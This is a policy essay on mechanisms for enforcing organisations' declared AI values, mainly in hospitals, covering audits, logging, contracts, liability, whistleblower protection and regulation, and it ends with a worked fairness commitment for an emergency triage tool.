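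In December 2025 a state audit by New York's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, concluded that the city's enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's consumer department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found 17 possible violations that the department had missed. The auditors could call these violations only possible because they too were uncertain which tools the law covered. Still, the gap between one and 17 shows that the city could have found many more problems under the law as written.

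Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. They work for a firm that sells bias audits, so they have an interest in telling employers to expect stricter enforcement. Better handling of complaints would have a limited effect, because applicants rarely know that software has rejected them. A register of every tool in use, including those that employers consider exempt, would give the city a total to measure compliance against.

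### False claims about AI in finance

American securities regulators have had more success with a simpler kind of claim. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers. Delphia had said that it used clients' data and AI to choose investments, but the SEC found that it could not do this. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

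In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold restaurants a system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the product eliminated the need for people to take orders, but according to the SEC, people had to step in for the vast majority of them. A hospital with a one-click "accept" button makes the opposite misrepresentation by passing off a machine's decision as a doctor's.

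These are cases of AI washing, which is easier to prove than value-washing. An investigator can examine the software, or count the orders that people handled, and compare the result with the advertisement, but no similar inspection would show whether a company "puts patients first".

Shareholders sued the insurer Cigna over its published statements about integrity and obeying the rules after regulators found serious failings in its Medicare business. In 2019 a US federal appeals court rejected the claim because the statements were too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on. Their vagueness protected Cigna in court, but it also made them useless as a guide to the company's conduct.

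A value becomes enforceable when a company describes it as a procedure. In 2022 the SEC fined an investment arm of the bank BNY Mellon $1.5 million over funds that considered environmental and social factors. The firm had stated or implied that every investment in the funds had undergone a particular quality review, but some had not. To show this, the SEC did not have to decide whether the investments were ethical.

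A hospital that promises "responsible AI" is in Cigna's position, while one that promises "a doctor reads the scan before seeing the AI's opinion" is in BNY Mellon's, because timestamps in the computer log could prove it wrong. But securities law protects investors, and many American hospitals are non-profits without shareholders. A patient harmed by a broken promise would need another kind of law.

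### Differences between hospitals and technology companies

Anthropic's argument about competitors mostly does not apply to hospitals. A company that pauses its research may do little good if its rivals continue theirs, but a hospital that tests its sepsis alert protects its own patients whatever other hospitals do. Testing may put the hospital at a financial disadvantage, which is a reason to ask for funding or a rule that binds all hospitals, but a poor reason to withdraw a promise to patients.

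The problem with New York's definition applies more directly to hospitals. Many clinical tools only "inform" a decision, and a hospital that could choose which tools a safety rule covered would be tempted to classify most of them this way. UnitedHealth's defence of nH Predict depends on a similar distinction between a tool that guides care and one that makes coverage decisions. A rule for hospitals would work better if it covered every tool whose output staff see before they decide.

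Patients are also in a weaker position than job applicants or corporate customers. An applicant who dislikes an employer's hiring software can, in theory, apply elsewhere, but a patient arriving by ambulance cannot compare hospitals' audits. Publishing a hospital's audit results is therefore useful mainly to regulators, buyers and doctors, who have more time and power to act on them.

Hospitals seldom face a public ultimatum like Hegseth's, so evidence that they have upheld a value to their own disadvantage is harder to find. A buyer, journalist or board member could ask a hospital to name one AI tool that it refused or switched off because of a declared value, and how much money that cost. If a hospital has used dozens of tools for several years and cannot name one, it has either been very lucky in its suppliers or never based a decision on the value.

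## Ways to hold organisations to their declared values

A board member who asks a hospital to name one tool it refused, and gets no answer, needs some way to act on that. Eight mechanisms are in use or under discussion:

| Mechanism | Who can use it | What triggers it | Sanction | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive-claims law | Regulators, attorneys general, sometimes customers | A false or misleading statement | Fines, corrections, court orders | Taxpayers, and the company if it loses |
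| Audit or certification | A regulator, or the organisation itself | A fixed date or an application | A lost certificate, or a fine if the law requires the audit | Usually the audited organisation |
| Logs and outcome monitoring | The hospital | A measure that crosses a limit | None on its own | The hospital |
| Purchasing contract | The hospital as buyer | A missed performance term | Refund, repair or cancellation | Both sides, through the price |
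| Liability | An injured patient or the family | Harm from careless conduct | Damages | Lawyers, insurers and the losing side |
| Physician-decision law | Insurance regulators | A refusal of care without proper review | Fines and orders | Insurers and their customers |
| Whistleblower protection | An employee | Reasonable belief in a danger or violation | Penalties for retaliation | The employer, though the employee risks a career |
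| Governance rights | An ethics body, board member or shareholder | A proposed decision | A veto or a vote | The organisation |

Most of the evidence on whether these change conduct comes from outside AI, because several are new and few have faced a proper test.

### Laws against false claims

A regulator can usually act on a false claim without proving that it injured a patient. American law broadly prohibits statements that would mislead a reasonable customer about something important, and it requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. An investigator can test Pieces' advertised rate of "under 1 error in 100,000" against that standard by asking questions that would not apply to a term like "patient-centred", such as how many summaries the company checked, how it chose them and what it counted as an error.

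This kind of law is fairly resistant to commercial pressure, since a company cannot defend a false number by saying the true one would have reduced sales. It is more vulnerable to politics, because an attorney general can decide not to sue. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal agency for false advertising, also has little power over non-profits, which include many hospitals.

Enforcing the law can lead a vendor to drop a specific promise without improving anyone's care, as in the earlier incentive model. Suppose one vendor advertises that its alert catches 85% of sepsis cases, and a test finds that it catches 78%. Its rival advertises a "commitment to early detection" and catches 60%. Only the first vendor is in legal danger, so a sensible lawyer would tell it to copy the rival's wording.

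One approach is to require companies to make specific commitments and then hold them to those commitments. Starting in 2028, an Illinois law of July 2026 will require large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The text passed by the Illinois General Assembly allows fines for breaking the framework or making misleading statements about following it, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. However, developers write their own frameworks, so they can reduce their legal risk by promising as little as the law allows.

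### Auditors who depend on their clients

An auditor can examine conduct that a company never advertised, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence on whether that matters comes from polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

From 1996, Gujarat required these factories to hire private auditors, who measured pollution three times a year and sent the regulator a report. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same factory for only three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Yet some audits sold for less than the measurements cost to take, which suggests that the auditors did not always take them.

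Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. Half kept the old system. For the other half, chosen at random, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central fund.
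- They sent a second team, unannounced, to repeat a random sample of the measurements. Each had a 20% chance of a repeat.
- In the second year, they linked auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system cut false passes by 80%. The factories then reduced their pollution too, probably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth, and the dirtiest ones reduced it most. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

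Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so nobody knows which mattered most. Rechecking a medical decision is also harder than remeasuring the smoke from a chimney. Still, a state could copy the basic design by charging every hospital a fee, assigning the auditors itself and rechecking a sample of patients' records.

### What hospital accreditation has achieved

American hospitals already pay accreditors to inspect them. The largest accreditor is the Joint Commission. A hospital that loses its accreditation may have trouble billing insurers, which is a much stronger sanction than most AI ethics schemes have.

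Whether accreditation makes patients safer is disputed. KFF Health News' *Benefit Of Multimillion-Dollar Industry That Accredits Hospitals Called Into Question In Study* (2018) describes a Harvard study in which accredited hospitals did not have lower death rates than hospitals inspected by state agencies. Porter reports in *Biased Against Accredited Hospitals?* that the Joint Commission said the study had serious methodological flaws. Even if the study was right, it could not show what happens without inspection, because both groups of hospitals were inspected.

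In reply to the study, Pellegrini (2019) counted 170 articles with a statistical analysis, 135 of which favoured accreditation or certification. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found better clinical outcomes in 15 studies and no effect in five. These counts probably overstate the benefits of accreditation, because a well-run hospital is more likely both to pass an inspection and to keep its patients alive. An evaluation that followed hospitals over time, *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, found no significant overall improvement and a possible, unexplained rise in deaths.

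The choice of accreditor does not seem to matter much either. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by a competitor, DNV. Only one of 24 outcomes differed significantly, which is about what chance would produce at the usual 5% level.

*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) used Medicare data from 1,984 hospitals to compare the weeks of unannounced Joint Commission inspections with the three weeks before and after. Patients admitted during an inspection were less likely to die within 30 days than those admitted before or after it. Staff apparently gave somewhat safer care during inspections, then returned to their usual practice even though the hospital remained accredited. Someone who inspects a hospital's use of AI on a known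 date once a year would probably see better practice than usual.

### A certificate for responsible AI

In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), the non-profit behind the voluntary model card, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. Under this guidance, hospitals should make someone responsible for AI, keep their boards informed, ask vendors how they tested their products, and monitor tools after installation. A voluntary certificate followed in June 2026. It does not validate individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. A certified hospital could therefore have good AI oversight procedures and still use a sepsis alert that misses most cases.

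The Joint Commission deliberately left the requirements flexible. Its executives told Healthcare Dive that they had considered prescribing who should sit on the governing committee, but then thought of small hospitals where the chief operating officer may also repair the boiler. The commission also lets hospitals decide which products need review. This is sensible for the executives' own example, a washing machine with AI in it, but it resembles the freedom that let employers in New York decide that their hiring tools were exempt.

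CHAI had earlier tried a more detailed approach. It consulted more than 60 experts over a year and produced a long guide with checklists. Elmore, Mello and colleagues (2025), who have all volunteered for CHAI, acknowledge in *Building Consensus for Responsible AI in Healthcare* that developers and hospitals found the guide too complex to adopt easily. A detailed standard may therefore have few users, but organisations can easily meet a flexible one without changing care.

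Cost is a problem with both. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, point out that nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and that many of these will have to trust what vendors tell them. They also ask why thousands of hospitals should each test the same product. A hospital doesn't re-examine every doctor it hires, because a state licensing board has already done so.

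CHAI proposed a network of private laboratories that would test products for everyone. The Biden administration favoured the idea, but the Trump administration opposes it. Critics fear that an industry-heavy coalition would protect the dominant vendors and act as an unofficial regulator. That fear is reasonable, but it supports having a public laboratory at least as much as having none. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the health sector asked the US health department for help with evaluating AI tools, so the demand exists.

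### The Illinois audit law

Illinois will require audits of AI developers, but not of hospitals. From 1 January 2028, developers of the largest models must hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in the United States. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and how well its internal controls work.

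The law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. Factories had the same power under Gujarat's old rules. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first. That could make it hard for a developer to replace a strict auditor, but an auditor with only four or five possible clients would have a strong reason not to offend any of them.

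Regulators may not see everything the auditor found, because the developer can redact trade secrets and security details before handing over the report. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. Only the attorney general can sue, so one sympathetic to developers could leave the law unenforced. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the chance of detection were 20%, a $1 million fine would deter only cheating that saved less than $200,000.

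The law would also do little for most patients. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as a chemical attack. That definition would almost certainly not cover a chatbot that gave bad medical advice to 1,000 people, one at a time.

Companies have another reason to keep audits narrow. Cooley (2026), a law firm that advises developers, warns that audit findings can become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. That is a good reason for the public to want audits, but it may also lead developers to put fewer doubts in writing.

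### Logs of what the AI did

An annual audit depends on what the organisation recorded during the year. *A global log for medical AI* describes MedLog, a protocol that creates a record each time a model runs. Each record has nine fields: technical details (such as the time), the model's version, the user, the patient, the inputs, the model's intermediate steps, the output, what happened next, and any feedback.

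A hospital in Bern, Switzerland, used it for three months with BEACON, a model that warns intensive care staff of circulatory or respiratory failure. Doctors had complained about frequent alarms just after patients arrived. The logs of 212 admissions confirmed that 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour, when doctors were already paying close attention, so the hospital made a small change in practice and stopped sending alarms during that hour.

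The logs also revealed a fault that staff could not have seen. Among patients who were about to deteriorate, the model's average risk score fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as their last blood test became older. The model had apparently learned that doctors order fewer tests when they are not worried. A doctor might have taken the falling score as good news, even though it fell only because nobody had tested the patient's blood for a day.

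On fairness, the model predicted circulatory failure less well for women, with an AUC of 0.81 against 0.87 for men. The team tracked this gap over 18-day periods with a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this period's gap − usual gap − allowance)

One bad period adds a little to the running total, and several in a row push it past a warning limit. In Bern the total reached 0.231, just above the limit of 0.225, and then fell. The rise was probably noise, because only 64 of the patients were women. The limit was also unreliable, since the team had calculated it from only two periods. With more patients, a hospital could use the same method to detect that a tool was becoming less fair months earlier than with an annual audit.

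A model's average accuracy can hide errors that are visible in its logs. Mount Sinai in New York kept logs for a model that predicts missed appointments. The predicted no-show rate for evening appointments was 32%, but the actual rate was 59%. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so the error barely affected the model's overall accuracy.

The hospital pays for the logs, decides who reads them and can ignore what they show without penalty. It might also prefer not to keep them, because an insurer could use them in a legal claim if they showed that software had suggested thousands of doubtful diagnoses that raised the hospital's income. There is also no evidence yet that logging improves patients' outcomes. The MedLog team suggests adding the records to the health data that patients can download, which would at least let someone outside the hospital look at them.

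### Purchasing contracts

A hospital can demand more from a vendor than the law requires. The strongest suggestion in the guidance from the Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI is that hospitals reserve the right to audit vendors' use of patient data and to penalise violations. The guidance is milder on performance, suggesting that hospitals request information about testing and discuss who will monitor the tool.

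Hospitals could apply the stricter approach to performance as well. Suppose a hospital pays $200,000 a year for a sepsis alert. Its contract could let it withhold $50,000 until the alert has caught at least 75% of cases in a test on the hospital's own patients. After two failed tests, the hospital could cancel without a fee, keep its logs, and get 90 days of help moving to another product. A vendor would probably charge more for these terms, but one that refused them altogether might lack confidence in its product.

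The right to leave is worth little if leaving costs too much. A hospital can cancel a separate sepsis product fairly easily, but leaving is harder when the alert is built into its health-record system, because replacing the whole system would cost far more than any refund. Small hospitals also have little bargaining power, though several could buy together or adopt a large hospital's contract as a template. Good studies of whether such terms change vendors' behaviour seem to be lacking, so the case for them rests mostly on common sense.

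Contracts survive a change of government better than regulations do. But they enforce the buyer's values, which may not be the patient's. An insurer, for example, could write a contract that penalised a vendor whenever patients stayed in rehabilitation longer than predicted.

### Lawsuits and laws that require a physician

Patients can enforce a declared value by suing if its neglect injures them. Courts ask whether a doctor or hospital took reasonable care, and Palmieri and colleagues expect courts to consult respected guidance such as the Joint Commission's. If a hospital never tested an alert that it should have tested under that guidance, a patient's lawyer could cite the failure as evidence. A doctor could cite it too, by arguing that the testing was the hospital's job. Courts may make some allowance for hospitals that could not afford the testing.

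Liability covers only injuries that somebody can trace, and it can also make care worse. Chen and colleagues suspected that fear of lawsuits explained why a Chinese chatbot recommended tests freely but drugs cautiously.

Other laws specify who must make a decision. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or another qualified clinician to make any decision that care is not medically necessary. Software can assist, but it cannot itself deny or delay care on those grounds, and the reviewer must consider the patient's own history. The law turns an insurer's promise that "physicians decide" into a duty that regulators can enforce.

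California's law does not settle what counts as a decision. If Cigna's doctors did sign refusals at a rate of one every 1.2 seconds, a physician technically made each of them. A stronger law would require the reviewer to open the patient's record, and would let regulators inspect the log and submit invented cases with known errors. Federal law also overrides many state rules for private Medicare plans, so a law like California's would probably not have helped Gene Lokken, whose family is suing UnitedHealth.

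### Employees who report problems

Staff often know that a promise is empty long before a regulator does, but those who say so may damage their careers. The Illinois law forbids AI developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a violation or a serious danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share reports every quarter with all directors except those accused in them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that this goes further than California's law, and that New York's has no such protection.

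The protection covers only employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson who learned that an error rate was invented would have to rely on other laws. The list of violations that carry the $1 million fine does not include retaliation, although Illinois has a separate Whistleblower Act. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is too early to know whether it changes anything.

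Hospitals could adopt the monthly update and the quarterly report to directors without waiting for a law. A nurse who reported that staff were silencing the sepsis alert would then know whether anyone had looked into it, and the board could not easily claim later that it hadn't known. Such a channel is most useful when a declared value conflicts with revenue, because managers then have the strongest reason to withhold bad news.

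### Vetoes, patient seats and company charters

All these mechanisms work after a decision or, at best, during it, whereas governance rights let someone stop it beforehand. In medical research, for example, institutional review boards have long reviewed studies on people, and a researcher cannot run a study that the board rejects. The Belmont Report of 1979 set out ethical principles for the boards' work, and federal rules later gave those principles legal force. Google's outside council had no comparable power to stop the company's projects.

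A hospital could give its AI committee a veto over switching on a tool. For the veto to hold when money is at stake, the committee should not report to the executive who wants the tool, and management alone should not be able to dissolve it. DeepMind's review panel did useful work until a reorganisation ended it.

Organisations could also give patients voting seats on their AI committees. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) suggest only that the AI team "could include" people who reflect patients' needs. A stronger requirement is possible, since federally funded community health centres in the United States generally must have boards with a patient majority. Patients also need to be paid. Elmore and colleagues describe someone who declined to help with CHAI's guide partly because the work was unpaid. If a committee pays its doctors but expects patients to volunteer,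 it will hear mostly from patients with money and free time.

Public benefit status, which OpenAI adopted in 2025, protects directors who put the company's stated mission ahead of profit, but it does not require them to do so. In Delaware, generally only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue directors for neglecting the mission, and shareholders are the most likely to gain from that neglect. The extra promises that Delaware's attorney general obtained from OpenAI are therefore worth more than the status, as long as future attorneys general are willing to enforce them.

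None of these rights has been through anything like the Gujarat experiment.

### When governments change their minds

Legal duties can be postponed before they take effect. The EU AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them days before that date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for listed uses, which include emergency triage of patients, as 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including many medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

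PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the official reason for the delay was to ensure that companies first had the technical standards and other support they needed. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that these standards translate the law into concrete procedures, and that work on them continues. The reason is fair, because a hospital supplier told to ensure "appropriate" accuracy, with no agreed way to measure it, would probably have hired a consultant and produced extensive documentation.

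Campaigners, including the network European Digital Rights, attacked the wider package as a rollback of fundamental rights when the Commission proposed it in 2025. The delay increases the number of exempt tools, because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, until their makers change the design significantly. It also rewards companies that did not prepare and gives everyone reason to think the next deadline may move too.

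The amendment also added new bans, gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, and widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, which could make fairness tests easier. But patients sorted by a triage system in 2027 will have fewer protections than the 2024 law provided for. American hospitals similarly lost the federal label rule after less than two years.

### Whether mandates cause box-ticking

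Some people would conclude that mandates are the problem, because a legal duty makes organisations aim for whatever the inspector checks. Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect use of the surgical checklist, but complications changed little. American employers learned to satisfy discrimination law with programmes that judges accepted as proof of compliance. On this view, a voluntary scheme at least attracts people who care. A mandate also costs small hospitals proportionally more, and filling in new forms leaves nurses less time for patients.

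Many mandates do lead to compliance in name only, but voluntary schemes have the same weakness. Companies chose to publish vague principles and set up councils without power. Voluntary schemes also attract the organisations that least need oversight.

What a rule makes organisations measure seems to matter more than whether it is compulsory. Gujarat's audits were compulsory before and after the experiment, but they were mostly paperwork while factories paid their own auditors, and became useful once someone rechecked the measurements. The American transplant rule was also compulsory, and it changed patients' waiting times because it banned a particular calculation. A hospital can satisfy a rule that it "have a fairness policy" by writing one, but a rule that it count the sick women its triage tool missed is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, although a determined hospital could still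 manipulate the count.

### Rewriting "our triage tool is fair"

Suppose a hospital uses AI to sort adults arriving at its emergency department into urgent and non-urgent, and its website says "our triage tool is fair". The hospital could replace that sentence with the following commitment, in which all the figures are invented:

| Part | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Measure | Among patients who needed emergency care, the share whom the tool rated non-urgent, counted separately for women and men. "Needed emergency care" means that within 24 hours of arrival the patient died, entered intensive care or had emergency surgery, here or elsewhere. |
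| Threshold | The two shares differ by no more than 5 percentage points, and neither is above 15%. The tool rates no more than 40% of all patients urgent. |
| Data source | The tool's logs and the hospital's records for every adult arrival in the past six months, plus state records for patients who went elsewhere. |
| Checker | An outside team that the state assigns and pays from a fee on all hospitals. It rereads a random 20% of the records. |
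| Deadline | Results appear on the hospital's website by 31 January and 31 July each year. |
| Consequence | If the tool fails, nurses return to the previous triage method within 14 days, and the vendor refunds its fee for the half-year. The tool stays off until it passes on new data. |

The 40% limit rules out the easy trick of rating everyone urgent. A tool that did this would miss nobody and treat women and men identically, but the sickest patients would wait behind less sick ones.

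In the first six months, 400 women and 400 men turn out to have needed emergency care. The tool had rated 64 of the women (16%) and 40 of the men (10%) non-urgent. The gap is six percentage points and the women's share is above 15%, so the tool fails both tests and the nurses take over.

The threshold has to suit the number of patients. If a tool really missed 10% of patients in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of more than five points only about 2% of the time with 400 patients in each group. With 100 in each, it would happen about 20% of the time, and a small hospital would keep switching off a fair tool. The hospital could combine its results with those of similar hospitals, or count misses over two years.

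The hospital should also measure its old triage method before it installs the tool. If nurses using that method missed 20% of the women, going back to it would make things worse. It would then be better for a senior nurse to see every patient the tool rates non-urgent until the vendor fixes the tool.

This commitment covers only one kind of fairness. An "urgent" rating could still be right more often for men than for women, and the hospital should say so. The hospital could also weaken or drop the commitment when the vendor offers a discount or a new government stops funding the checks. It should therefore promise to announce any change 90 days in advance and keep the old version online, so that staff and patients have time to ask why.
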